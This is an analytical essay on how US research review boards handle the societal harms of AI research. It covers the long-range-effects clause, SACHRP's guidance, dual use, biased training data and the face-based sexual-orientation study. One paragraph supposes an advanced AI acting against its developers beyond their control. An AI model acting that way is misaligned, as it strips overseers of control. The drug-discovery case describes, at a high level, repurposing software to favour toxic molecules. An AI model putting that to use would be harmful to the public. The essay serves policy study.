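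Boards may also lack the competence to judge long-range effects. According to Rothstein, few American boards have the expertise, time or budget to study effects on society, and there is no mechanism for resolving conflicts between different boards' decisions. Two universities could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same technology. The 1978 commission wanted scientists to make up one third to two thirds of each board so that it could analyze the kinds of proposals it usually received, which for a hospital board are mostly medical. This objection is practical, though, and new members or outside consultants might overcome it.

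In a master's thesis in bioethics at the University of Minnesota, Benya accepts that there are good reasons for the clause but points out that a review board is one of the few places where scientists have to think about the ethics of their work at all. If the board leaves out the effects on society, researchers may never consider them, and may conclude that they don't need to. Scientists in an earlier interview study at Stanford said they met their responsibility to consider such effects in their publications and grant proposals. Benya sees a conflict of interest there, because people write such documents to promote their research and have little reason to dwell on the harm it might do.

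### Direct harm and remote harm

In March 2022, SACHRP rejected the view that boards need not consider risks to non-subjects, which some people infer because the approval criteria refer only to risks to subjects. It found nothing in the regulations that forbids boards from considering non-subjects. It also pointed to the duty to report risks to "others" and the rule that boards must consider risks to the fetus when pregnant women take part in research. As a precedent, it cited the reparations that the US government made, beginning in 1975, to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from the men in the Tuskegee study.

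SACHRP still had to reconcile its position with the long-range-effects clause, which it described as "a useful boundary". On its reading, boards should consider direct and immediate effects on individuals and communities from a study's design, its conduct or the dissemination of its results, but not the effects of applying those results. For example, a paper can stigmatize a group as soon as people read it, before anyone applies the findings, so boards should consider that harm.

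To decide which risks to non-subjects deserve attention, SACHRP proposed that boards look at four features:

- **Probability** is how likely the harm is.
- **Magnitude** is how severe or extensive it would be.
- **Foreseeability** is whether anyone could reasonably predict it, for instance from earlier studies of similar treatments. An unlikely harm may be foreseeable, and a harm that nobody could have foreseen may turn out to be common.
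- **Causal proximity** is how directly the harm comes from the research, as opposed to later events or other people's choices.

SACHRP illustrates these with a study that exposes a subject to an infectious agent. A relative who lives at close quarters with the subject may well catch the infection and become seriously ill. That harm is probable, serious, foreseeable and causally proximal, so the board should consider it. But if a doctor then gives the sick relative a drug outside its approved uses, and the drug causes a rare toxic reaction, SACHRP regards that reaction as too remote from the research to count.

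A harm can also be likely but remote. SACHRP imagines an experimental operation after which half of the patients need a long recovery. Their families will probably suffer, but whether they lose income or neglect other duties depends on their circumstances. The committee would leave these effects out of a board's review, even if they were common and serious.

SACHRP illustrates the difference between direct and speculative effects with an example based on a 1997 study. Researchers study aggression in the younger brothers of adolescents with a juvenile record, to test whether brain chemistry can predict violence. The research could stigmatize the family of any adolescent with a record, whether or not that family took part. SACHRP counts this as a direct effect, which the board could reduce by asking for changes to the design or to how the researchers present their results. The findings might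 also lead officials to put such families under surveillance, or to force the brothers into prevention programs run like boot camps. SACHRP considers these effects speculative and contingent, and so outside the board's concern.

In this example, whether the board considers a harm depends only on how the harm is caused. A boy whom the authorities sent to a boot camp would probably suffer more than one whose neighbors thought badly of him, but the board considers only the neighbors' opinion. SACHRP can reply that a board has some control over how researchers describe a group and none over what a legislature does. That is a reason to divide the work this way, but not to think the harm from legislation is less important.

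SACHRP's own examples also suggest that causal proximity is hard to judge. It says that a study of a cluster of adolescent suicides might directly harm families by stigmatizing them, but that an insurer's refusal to sell them life insurance would be a remote harm. Yet the same document lists discrimination in life insurance among the risks to relatives when a study finds a gene for early dementia. SACHRP also discusses a study that used credit scores to predict how well surgical trainees would perform. It lists discrimination against low-income applicants as a possible harm, but most of that discrimination would occur only if hospitals used the finding to select trainees, which looks like an effect of applying knowledge. The problem matters for AI because much machine learning research consists of predicting one thing about people from another.

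SACHRP tried to limit the additional work for boards. It recommended that they consider non-subjects only where the risk is greater than the ordinary risks of daily life, and that they rely on other bodies with the relevant expertise, such as radiation safety and biosafety committees. It also said boards should take particular responsibility for people who may not know that a study endangers them and so cannot protect themselves. These recommendations have not changed the criteria in section 46.111.

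They also leave a large gap, which SACHRP admitted. Research on data that do not identify anyone often needs no board review, yet its findings can still harm a group. SACHRP left sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors to address such harm, but proposed no procedure for any of them.

### How board members handle social risks

SACHRP stated that many boards already routinely consider risks to non-subjects, but interviews with board members suggest that practice is less settled. For *How IRBs View and Make Decisions about Social Risks*, Klitzman (2013) contacted the leaders of 60 boards and interviewed leaders from 34 of them, as well as 12 other members and administrators. *From anonymity to "open doors"* appears to use the same 46 interviews and describes them in more detail. The researchers chose every fourth institution from a list of the 240 with the most NIH funding.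 They interviewed each person by telephone for one to two hours, and 28 of the interviewees were chairs or co-chairs.

Klitzman found that boards struggled to assess social risks and benefits and to balance them against those for individuals. Boards differed in how they did this, how much weight they gave to social risks, and whether they considered them at all. Part of the difficulty was that harm to a group can also indirectly harm the subjects a board must protect. For example, a study of alcohol use in a small, identifiable community may damage the reputation of the whole community, including the members who took part. Interviewees were also unsure how much responsibility researchers and boards had for wider problems such as health inequalities.

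These findings cast doubt on whether boards apply the clause uniformly. One board might treat a risk of stigma as a risk to subjects, while another might dismiss the same risk as a social effect outside its remit. But interviews record what people say about their work, so they cannot establish how often boards have changed or refused a study because of a social risk. The sample also came from institutions with large amounts of medical funding, and Klitzman published the results nine years before SACHRP made its recommendations. Boards that now review many AI studies may behave differently.

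### Rules in other countries

The American clause is unusual. A supplement to Rothstein and Zimmerer's 2024 article in *Science* (volume 385, page 145) compares the rules on biomedical research ethics in 22 countries. Scholars from each country said whether its laws and policies require, permit or forbid ethics committees to consider the implications of research for society, such as its effects on the economy, public health and fairness in health. They answered the same question about any implications beyond the period of the research. Only the United States was listed as forbidding either, and it was listed as forbidding both.

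"Permit" covers several different situations, which Rothstein and colleagues separate into four grades. The table gives the number of countries in each category.

| What the rules provide | Societal implications | Longer-term implications |
|---|---|---|
| Committees must consider them | 8 | 3 |
| Committees may consider them, and the rules say so | 3 | 3 |
| Committees may generally consider them, and must for some research | 1 | 2 |
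| The rules are silent | 6 | 10 |
| The rules are silent, but committees consider them for other reasons or may have to | 3 | 3 |
| Committees may not consider them | 1 | 1 |

The eight countries in the first row for societal implications are Canada, China, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The countries in that row for longer-term implications are Argentina, Germany and Mexico, although the answer in the report on Argentina is "permit".

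The comparison is better evidence of written rules than of what committees do. In nine countries, committees are permitted to consider societal implications because the rules don't address the question. Even a requirement may be weaker than it sounds. The British entry relies on a policy for health service committees that refers to the benefits of research for society and a fair distribution of benefits and risks, but contains little about harm from later uses of the results. The entry's author adds that nobody knows whether any particular committee follows the policy, or how well.

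The method also has problems. Each answer is the opinion of one or a few experts, and Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that others in the same country might disagree. The lead authors sent out the American answers as samples, and some of Argentina's answers about likely support for reform repeat them almost word for word, so the national reports are not fully independent.

Even the American entry is open to argument. The clause directly supports the prohibition on considering longer-term implications, but Rothstein says only that it "arguably" covers societal ones. If SACHRP is right, it covers just some of those. A board could then consider an infection that spreads from a trial into the surrounding town, because that public health effect comes directly from the study. The United States is still the only one of the 22 countries where the scholars found a written instruction to leave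 out any of these effects.

The supplement also covered funders. For ten of the countries, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, the scholars reported that at least some funders require applicants to consider societal implications and long-term consequences. The United States was among the other twelve. Rothstein found no consistent requirement for applicants there, though he noted that NIH grant review panels may consider these matters and that the NIH funds separate research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genomics.

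## Which societal harms of AI research escape the boards?

Some harms escape the boards because no board sees the study, and others because the long-range-effects clause bars the board from considering them. This section mainly covers dual use, poor representation in data and harm to minority groups, which Stanford's reviewers often raise.

### Harm from the research and harm from its use

Research can do harm while it is under way. If a hospital tests a diagnostic model and its doctors act on wrong answers, the study itself harms patients. In one of SACHRP's examples, a study harms bystanders because researchers use wearable sensors in public places and record people who never agreed to take part. Few people would deny that the researchers are responsible for such harm.

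Responsibility is harder to assign when somebody else uses the results. If a second hospital reads the published paper, builds the same model and misdiagnoses its own patients, its managers made their own decision to use it. Bernstein and colleagues argue that computing researchers still bear some responsibility, because others may use their systems as instruments of power. Stanford HAI says the same of funding agencies. The opposite view is that the people who misuse a result are to blame, especially if they could have done the same without it. In *Author Note* (2022), Kosinski and Wang rely partly on this view to defend their study of sexual orientation and faces, saying that it gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy.

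Researchers seem to deserve more blame for misuse the more easily they could have foreseen it and the more they added to what the user could already do. The long-range-effects clause doesn't settle how much blame they deserve, because it limits only what a board reviews.

### Dual use

Dual use arises because knowing how to avoid a danger often means knowing how to create it. A model that predicts which chemicals are poisonous can help a drug company reject them, but it could also help someone looking for a poison.

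The organizers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for new medicines, to speak about how people might misuse such technology. The company's researchers had never considered this before, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). To prepare, they changed software that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it favored them. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic.

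The researchers did not make any of these molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational methods for finding cancer drugs, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such software but did not show that the new molecules are poisonous. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to produce and test one. But the researchers warned that many companies synthesize chemicals to order, with few checks on what customers request.

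This work did not need board review because its data described chemicals, as in the toxicity project, and so it involved no human subjects as section 46.102 defines them. NIH grants had helped pay for the company's machine learning software, but federal funding does not trigger review without human subjects. Even if patient records had brought the project before a board, the long-range-effects clause would still have excluded the risk of weapons from the review, since a person who made one would be applying the knowledge gained.

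The exercise itself did not poison anyone, so any harm would come almost entirely from later users. However, the researchers controlled what they published and withheld operational details.

The main lesson for governance is that well-meaning experts can miss a serious risk in their own work until somebody asks about it. The researchers said they had no training in thinking about misuse and that machine learning research did not require it. They recommended that applicants to funders and review boards describe the broader impact of their work. They also proposed controlled access to models, better ethics training for computing students, and a hotline for reporting anyone who tried to develop toxic molecules for harmful purposes. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that some of them later briefed the White House Office of Science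 and Technology Policy.

A similar case at Stanford suggests that a question on a form can alert researchers to possible misuse, as the conference invitation did, without showing them how to prevent it. Researchers there proposed an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. According to Stanford HAI, they recognized the possible misuse while working through the examples in the ESR's instructions. They promised to publicize the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel asked for stronger measures, but after consulting policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the team concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate.

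Other review bodies do not reliably fill the gap either. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, found no legally binding requirements to reduce the risk that people will misuse AI models trained on biological data. They cite an analysis of more than 1,100 such models, of which fewer than 1.5 percent had any safeguards against misuse, though most of the models pose no substantial risk. Biosafety committees and federal funders review certain experiments on dangerous pathogens before they begin, but a 2024 federal policy only recommended that institutions voluntarily review computational models. An executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace that policy, and they had not released a new one when Hanke and colleagues wrote. A risky biological model can therefore escape review by both the IRB and the biosafety committee because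 the research involves no human subjects or organisms.

### Representation in data

Developers usually train a model on examples to make as few errors as possible overall. If only a few of the examples come from one group, errors on those examples add little to the total, and the model may never learn the patterns that matter for that group.

Suppose researchers build a model that detects a skin disease from photographs and test it on 1,000 people, 950 with light skin and 50 with dark skin.

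| Group | People tested | Correct results | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Dark skin | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 961 | 96.1% |

The researchers could truthfully report an accuracy of 96.1 percent, although the model is wrong about two in every five people with dark skin. The overall figure is an average weighted by the size of each group:

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

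The model will be only 79 percent accurate at a clinic where half the patients have dark skin.

Trying to improve a system's overall accuracy can make it worse for a small group. Suppose a new version is right about 99 percent of people with light skin but only 50 percent of those with dark skin. If overall accuracy still rises to about 96.6 percent, a team that looked only at this number would choose the new version. Scoring each group separately would reveal the problem, but a small group's score is uncertain. With only 50 people, a measured accuracy of 60 percent is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent.

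Real systems have shown the same pattern. Bernstein and colleagues cite an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software was less accurate for women and for people with darker skin, and especially inaccurate for women with dark skin. Such an audit shows that a system treats groups unequally, but it doesn't by itself prove that the training data are the cause.

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) provides more direct evidence about training data. Kosinski trained models to tell liberals from conservatives and tested them across countries. A model trained on 862,770 American users of a dating website correctly told the liberal from the conservative in 67 percent of British pairs. A model trained on 47,885 British users managed 70 percent. The American dataset was 18 times as large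 but gave worse results for British people, presumably because it represented them less well. The difference is small, though, and the study compared whole countries rather than minorities within one dataset.

When a dataset escapes review, no board checks whether people are missing from it, so this harm goes unexamined. The rule that lets the dataset escape depends on where the data come from. Public photographs usually escape because they fall outside the definition of a human subject or under the exemption for publicly available information. Medical images without names usually escape through the definition alone.

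A board has more influence when researchers recruit people for a non-exempt study. Section 46.111 of the federal regulations makes the equitable selection of subjects a condition of approval, so a board could ask why a trial of the skin model had recruited so few people with dark skin. But this criterion does not require the sample to match the people on whom others will eventually use the model. It also would not cover the original training data if the researchers had downloaded them before the trial.

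The long-range-effects clause also lets a board consider wrong diagnoses that participants receive during a trial, but not those that patients receive after other hospitals adopt the model, because these are an effect of applying the results. The researchers seem more responsible for this later harm than they would be for a poisoner's actions, because the hospitals are using the model as its makers intended and it was already defective when they received it.

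More representative data would not solve every problem. Stanford HAI describes a proposal for an AI tool to diagnose certain cancers. Panelists worried that well-known racial and economic disparities in cancer treatment and outcomes would carry over into the model. Data that included every group in the right proportion could still record years of unequal care. The team and the panel also considered whether insurers might use an accurate diagnosis to deny coverage. Bernstein and colleagues note that unbiased face recognition could still help an authoritarian state track down dissidents.

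### Harm to minority groups

Researchers may learn a general pattern from some members of a minority, and other people can then use that pattern against members who were never in the study. *The study has been approved by the IRB* (pervade_team, 2017), an essay from a research project on data ethics, describes this as a reversal of the usual order in human-subjects research, where studying individuals may lead to effects on populations.

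The essay responded to a study by two Stanford researchers, Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, that became public in September 2017. *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) used photographs that the two had collected from a US dating website. According to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*, the final sample contained 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people, with equal numbers of gay and straight people and of men and women. All were white, and the researchers told the New York Times that they could not find enough profiles of gay people from ethnic minorities for a valid result.

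Existing face recognition software turned each face into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained a model to find differences between the numbers for gay and straight people. They then tested the model on pairs of photographs. Each pair showed one gay and one straight person of the same sex, and the model had to identify which was which. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Test | Men | Women |
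|---|---|---|
| Model with one photograph of each person | 81% | 71% |
| Model with five photographs of each person | 91% | 83% |
| Human judges | 61% | 54% |

These figures do not mean that the model could pick gay men out of a crowd with 91 percent accuracy. Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay, 47 would be gay. Of the ten it rated most likely, nine would be. The psychologist William Cox made a less favorable estimate in The New York Times' *Why Stanford Researchers Tried to Create a 'Gaydar' Machine* (2017). He assumed that 5 percent of people are gay and that the model is right about 91 percent of individuals. It would then label about 130 of every 1,000 people as gay, and 85 of them would be straight. Cox's calculation treats a score for pairs as a score for individuals, so Kosinski and Wang's example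 is the better guide. But under either calculation, a government that used the model to find gay people would expose many of them and wrongly accuse many others.

#### What Stanford's board decided

Kosinski and Wang state that Stanford's review board approved the research, and the draft paper carried the same statement on its cover page. They add on their data page that they published the anonymized data with the board's permission. After the study caused an outcry, the American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal that had accepted the paper, examined the researchers' documents to confirm that the board had vetted the study, and KQED reported that the paper passed.

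The board's reasons are less clear, because its file is not public. "Approved" might mean a vote of the full board or a quicker decision by one member, and researchers may use the word loosely for an exemption. In its essay, pervade_team guesses that the board found no added risk to the people in the photographs, who had already stated their preferences on a dating site. This is plausible, but the photographs may not have been the only reason for review. The researchers also hired people online to judge the faces and measured how well they did, which is information about the judges, so the judges were probably human subjects.

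Stanford's board also approved Kosinski's later study of political orientation, which used the faces of 1,085,795 people, so the earlier decision does not seem to have been an isolated oversight.

The board had jurisdiction in this case, but the long-range-effects clause limited what it could consider. If police in a country that punishes homosexuality trained a similar model, they would be applying knowledge gained in the research, so the board should not count that risk, however serious. But the essay goes too far when it says the law forbids boards to consider any later consequences for people outside a study. Under SACHRP's 2022 reading of the clause, a board should consider stigma that comes directly from a study or its publication. One of its examples is research on impulsive behavior in an identifiable community, where SACHRP warns that releasing the results without first consulting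 the community could cause further harm. A board that took this view in 2017 could have asked the researchers to consult gay and lesbian organizations about how to present their findings.

#### The dispute over publication

Kosinski and Wang defend the study as a warning. They say the results disturbed them and they thought for a long time about whether to publish. They published because governments and companies were already using software to infer intimate traits from faces, while the people at risk knew little about it. They used standard methods and widely available tools, and according to pervade_team, Kosinski did not release the finished model. In a New York Times interview, he asked whether researchers could live with themselves if they knew about such a danger and told nobody.

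Kosinski and Wang also point to an earlier success. In 2013 Kosinski published a paper showing that people's Facebook "likes" could reveal private traits, and within weeks Facebook stopped making likes public by default. The timing suggests that such research can lead to better protection, but does not prove that the paper caused the change. Kosinski and Wang acknowledge that faces are harder to protect. They doubt that privacy laws can stop hackers or foreign intelligence services, and argue that the safety of gay people ultimately depends on human rights and social tolerance.

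Two American gay rights organizations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called the study "junk science" that threatened people's safety and privacy. Other critics compared it to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from the face. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, a 2024 critique, uses the study as an example of the revival of such ideas. Cox suggested that the model might have learned something other than the shape of faces, since gay people tend to post higher-quality photographs on dating sites.

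The researchers have a reasonable answer to some of this criticism. They cropped the images to the face, obtained similar results on a separate set of Facebook photographs, and found that the outline of the face alone was enough to classify men with above 70 percent accuracy and women with above 60 percent. Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, also reproduced two of the models using independently collected photographs, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. But the New York Times reported that accuracy fell to 74 percent when the model had to separate gay men's Facebook photographs from straight men's dating photographs, so the source of a picture seems to matter. Kosinski and Wang reply that privacy is at risk even if the model relies on grooming or style, because people cannot easily change all the habits that reveal their sexual orientation.

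The critics have a stronger case on the study's biological claims. The paper said that its results gave "strong support" to a theory that traces sexual orientation partly to hormones before birth, and that they advanced understanding of the origins of sexual orientation. The study did not measure hormones, and Kosinski and Wang now write that the research was never about those origins. They could have warned about privacy without claiming support for the theory, which could add to stigma by presenting gay people as biologically different.

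It remains uncertain whether the study did more good than harm. Misuse is plausible. Partnership on AI's *AI bias is putting LGBTQIA people at risk* (2026) cites evidence from Human Rights Watch that governments have used surveillance technology to find LGBTQIA people where same-sex relationships are a crime, though this does not show that anyone used this study to do so. Even if the charge that the study is junk science is correct, the danger remains, because police can arrest people based on a machine's inaccurate output.

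### Jobs, elections and loss of control

Some other harms, such as AI's part in lowering wages, which Bernstein and colleagues mention, do not fit under these headings. If researchers develop software that does the work of a call center, the staff who later lose their jobs are not subjects, and their losses come from an employer's decision to apply the results. The clause would exclude these losses even if the study had human subjects. A trial inside a real call center, however, could cause someone to lose work during the study. A board could consider that harm, within the limits that SACHRP proposed.

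Research can affect elections in similar ways. Kosinski argues that even modestly accurate guesses about people's views could have a large effect when campaigns apply them to whole populations. Such a campaign would be a later user of the research. But if researchers tested political messages on thousands of voters just before a close election, the experiment itself might change the result. The voters would be subjects, and a board could review the effects on them. It is less clear whether the board could treat a changed result as a direct effect of the study or would have to exclude it as an effect on public policy.

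Loss of control means that an advanced AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. This could happen during the research, before anyone has applied the findings, so the clause might not exclude it. But developers can build and test such a system without obtaining information about any living person, in which case an IRB would have no human-subjects study to review, even if the system could harm everyone.

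### Which obstacle applies to which harm

One obstacle is enough to keep a harm out of a board's review, and several often apply at once. A private company without federal money could avoid the Common Rule in any row of the table, because a study's funding doesn't depend on the kind of harm.

| Harm | No human subject | Exempt | Long-range-effects clause | No federal money | Where a board has partial reach |
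|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Usually, if the data describe chemicals or proteins | Sometimes, if the data come from people | Excludes misuse by others | Possible, but not the obstacle in the drug-discovery case | Direct harm during a study that has human subjects |
| Poor representation in data | Often, with public or de-identified data | Often, with public data or health records | Excludes errors after others adopt the model | Possible | Fair selection of subjects in a non-exempt study |
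| Harm to minority groups | Often, with public or de-identified data | Often, with public data | Excludes later surveillance or discrimination; the main obstacle in the face study | Possible | Stigma from the study or its publication, on SACHRP's reading |
| Lost jobs | Usually | Sometimes, as in surveys of workers | Excludes losses after employers adopt the system | Possible | Direct harm to workers during a workplace trial |
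| Effects on elections | Sometimes; experiments on voters do have subjects | Sometimes, if the experiment is brief and harmless | Excludes later use by campaigns; unclear for the experiment itself | Possible | Effects on the voters who take part |
| Loss of control | Usually | Rarely relevant | Unclear if the harm occurs during the research | Possible | Risks to people who take part in tests of the system |

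## Could the existing boards take on these harms?

Thousands of review boards already exist, so one remedy would be to have them consider harms to society as well. Bioethicists have debated this for about twenty years, mostly for medical and genetic research. Both sides accept that research can harm people who take no part in it, but they disagree about whether a committee designed to protect subjects should deal with that harm.

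### The argument over third parties

The older debate concerned "third parties", people outside a study whom the research may harm. In 2006 the bioethicists Resnik and Sharp argued in *IRB: Ethics & Human Research* that the general moral duty to avoid doing harm requires boards to protect third parties as well as subjects, but that boards should ignore risks to people whom a study does not directly affect. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, a 2008 article, summarizes their argument with the further limit that boards should address risks to third parties when they can identify and prevent those risks.

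The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in the same journal a year later. *Third-Party Risks in Research* (Hausman, 2007) separates the risks of carrying out a study (process-related) from the risks of its findings (outcome-related). As a controversial example of outcome-related risk, he says that research on Arab culture influenced how American military personnel interrogated suspected terrorists. Most of the societal harms of AI research, including dual use and errors after a model's adoption, are outcome-related.

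Hausman begins with a case that seems to favor Resnik and Sharp. Doctors at the University of Wisconsin wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a patient who was dying of liver failure, to keep the patient alive until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the organ might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The board limited its review to the patient's risks only after receiving assurances that other parties knew about the wider danger.

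He also rejects the objection that third-party risks are too numerous and complex for a board to handle, because any other body would face the same problem and general rules could keep it manageable. He still thinks boards are the wrong bodies to review these risks, for four reasons.

One objection to using the existing boards is that somebody must first decide which risks to third parties are acceptable, and boards neither make public policy nor coordinate their decisions. This is true, but a national body could write the policy and leave boards to apply it, much as they now apply the Common Rule.

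Another objection is that research on plants, animals or materials can also endanger people. The boards would be overloaded if they reviewed all of it, but if they reviewed only the research on human subjects, they would duplicate the work of whoever reviewed the rest. This objection is particularly strong for AI, where much of the riskiest work uses no data about people.

Protecting third parties may also compete with protecting subjects, as Resnik and Sharp themselves noted. For example, a board worried about subjects infecting others might want researchers to confine the subjects for weeks.

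Finally, subjects usually consent to their risks and may get something in return, whereas third parties often cannot consent. Hausman concludes that third parties need stricter protection, and expects a single committee would apply the same standard to everyone. But boards already follow extra rules for research on children and prisoners, so they can apply more than one standard.

Hausman thinks the case against reviewing outcome-related risks is even stronger. A university's board does not represent the many people who might gain or lose from a discovery, and he believes that those at risk should have some say in how society regulates research. In his view, only representative institutions could give them that say, and he concedes that they had not yet done so. His argument therefore leaves third parties unprotected for now, and imperfect protection might be better than none. The same argument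 also counts against any panel of professors, including Stanford's.

OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) summarizes a federal workshop in September 2021 at which Resnik and Hausman both spoke. The organizers excluded risks that arise from the knowledge gained, so the discussion did not cover most of the harms at issue here. SACHRP agreed with Resnik the following year, but only about direct harms.

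### The proposal to count group harm

A more recent proposal does extend to AI. Chapman, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, ask whether the Common Rule should protect groups as well as individuals. The article appeared online in November 2023 and in print in the February 2025 issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. It identifies three parts of the rule that need reconsideration:

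- **The assessment of risks and benefits.** Investigators should systematically consider potential group harm when they design a study, and boards should do so when they review it.
- **Disclosure.** Researchers should tell participants about any potential group harm when they ask for consent.
- **Waivers of consent.** Regulators should reconsider, with group interests in mind, when a board may let researchers go ahead without asking people.

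The change to waivers could matter most for AI. A board may now waive consent only if, among other conditions, the research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects. A study of a hundred thousand medical records may meet this condition because it poses little risk to any one patient, even if its findings could lead insurers to avoid a whole ethnic group. If the risk to the group also counted, the board might have to refuse the waiver. Researchers who could not practicably contact that many patients would then have to redesign the study or abandon it.

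The proposal is more tentative than its critics suggest. Chapman and colleagues call for more public discussion, empirical research and ethical analysis before anyone settles on a policy. *Wanted, but Elusive* (Chapman et al., 2025), a reply to commentators, explains that they mainly wanted to start a discussion about what, if anything, should be done.

They succeeded, since the journal printed 15 commentaries and an editorial with the article. *Beyond Individual Consent* (Yang, 2025) found the case for reform compelling. *Beyond Individual Responsibility* (Eitenberger, Baugh and colleagues, 2025) called for structural solutions based on justice, while *Research and Reasons* (Rhodes and Blanchard, 2025) defended the long-range-effects clause.

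Other writers have pressed for a wider remit. Doerr and Meeder (2022), in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, asked whether the regulations prevent a full ethical review of research using very large health datasets. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* (2024) urges boards to assess how portable brain scanners that rely on AI affect society.

Elisa Hurley, writing as executive director of PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research oversight, gave two reasons why AI in particular puts pressure on the present rule. A model trained on data from an unequal society will tend to carry the inequality into future decisions. The problem is also hard to find and correct, because people often cannot tell how the model reaches its answers. The first reason supports early review, because a board could ask where the data come from before training begins.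 The second seems a better reason to test finished models, since a board reviewing a proposal has no model to inspect.

Hurley also argued that researchers receive public money and cooperation on the understanding that they will serve the public good, so it is fair to ask them to consider how others may use their work. She left open whether to delete the clause or set up a separate review like Stanford's.

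### The reply from Stanford

The editorial in the same issue favored a separate review. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, agree that researchers must try to foresee and prevent group harm, and that communities at risk should have the power to protect their interests. But they oppose expanding the boards' remit and recommend the ESR as one of several alternatives. Two of the four authors, Margaret Levi and David Magnus, help run the ESR, so they have direct experience of such a review and a stake in its reputation.

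Their most convincing objection is to relying on consent. A person who declines to join a study because it might harm their group is still exposed if enough other members agree to take part. In the Stanford study of faces and sexual orientation, for example, a gay man could not have protected himself by keeping his photograph out of the dataset. Telling participants about group harm may still matter to people who do not want to contribute to it.

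This objection does not apply to the proposal that boards themselves assess group harm. It even supports that proposal, because people who cannot avoid a risk by refusing it have a greater need for someone else to examine it.

Waeiss and colleagues add that the consent process is already overburdened. Researchers often focus on the written form at the expense of a real conversation, and it is unclear how well participants understand what they agree to. Adding a paragraph about group harm could also shift responsibility for judging the study from the researcher to the participant. These are good reasons not to make disclosure the main safeguard, but not necessarily reasons to leave it out.

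The editorial also warns that it is hard to identify which group is at risk. Researchers may use a familiar social category as a poor substitute for the people they studied, and a general demand for community engagement could reinforce that mistake. Data analysis can also create new groups. Suppose a model finds that people who shop late at night and move house often are likely to miss loan payments. They could all find it harder to borrow, but they have no organization for researchers to consult and may not know that they form a group. Where a community exists, consultation takes up its members' time. The ESR has much the same difficulty identifying groups, however, since it also asks applicants to name those their work may harm.

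The editorial also argues that nobody has strong evidence that compliance with boards protects participants. Some later data are consistent with this doubt. In a 2025 study, Tsan found that three of five measures of subject protection worsened under the revised Common Rule: missing consent, missing authorization to use medical records, and research that continued after a board's approval had lapsed. Serious, unanticipated injuries and other adverse events related to research did not change as compliance worsened, although such events may be too rare to reveal a small effect. But weak evidence for boards is not evidence for an alternative such as the ESR, which also needs evidence that it prevents harm.

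These objections reflect Waeiss and colleagues' view that researchers are the main safeguard, because only researchers are involved at every stage. They also argue that relying on boards may encourage researchers to leave the ethics to somebody else. They want universities to reward ethical conduct in tenure and promotion decisions, and funders to pay for costly steps to reduce harm.

Good character is not enough, however, since the researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals were conscientious and still overlooked the possible misuse of their software. An outside check is also most valuable when researchers do not care about the harm. Any compulsory review could encourage researchers to hand over responsibility to the reviewers. The editorial acknowledges a version of this problem, warning that reviews like the ESR could become a perfunctory checklist as they expand.

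### The charge that boards already do too much

Some scholars want boards to review less research. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, a history of the federal regulation of social science, notes that the regulatory definitions seem to cover much research that is neither medical nor experimental. The AAUP's *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* describes growing complaints from social scientists and humanists. When federal officials proposed to remove most social science from board review, an article in Social Science Space (2015) urged scholars who supported the change to speak up because opponents were already pushing back. The final rule instead made much of this work exempt.

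*"Beneficence" and Its Discontents* (Tapscott, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to hope that reforming the boards will make social science more ethical. Medical researchers broadly agree on what counts as a benefit or a harm, since nearly everyone would rather be well than ill, but social scientists have no such agreement. For instance, one reviewer may see a study that weakens public trust in the police as harmful, while another may see it as overdue.

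A reader who commented on Hurley's article recalled realizing at a PRIM&R meeting that some board staff would regard research as harmful if it could support the case for gun control. This is only one person's account. The reader still wanted boards to consider later effects.

The charge of overreach is weaker where people agree about the harm. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, would object to a diagnostic model that misses cancers in patients with dark skin. A narrower remit that covered foreseeable errors of this kind but excluded effects on public policy would avoid much of the difficulty.

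Fleischman and colleagues, who defended the long-range-effects clause in 2011, considered the social implications of research a matter for public scrutiny and professional discussion, rather than for a board's decision about a particular study. Their approach would spare individual researchers a local committee's politics, but the United States has no permanent public body to lead such a discussion. According to Rothstein and colleagues, the federal government had appointed six bioethics commissions or similar bodies since 1974, and none had existed since 2017. The National Academies and other institutions study particular technologies, but nobody has a continuing duty to do so.

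### Boards inside companies

A company that pays for its own research can usually set its own rules for reviewing it. Microsoft Research has an ethics review program, and Stanford modeled the ESR on it, according to PRIM&R. Such a program does not have to follow the Common Rule's definition of a human subject or its clause on long-range effects, unless federal money or another regulation brings the work under the rule. It can therefore define "human subject" broadly enough to include people whose data are public or who will only feel the effects of a system.

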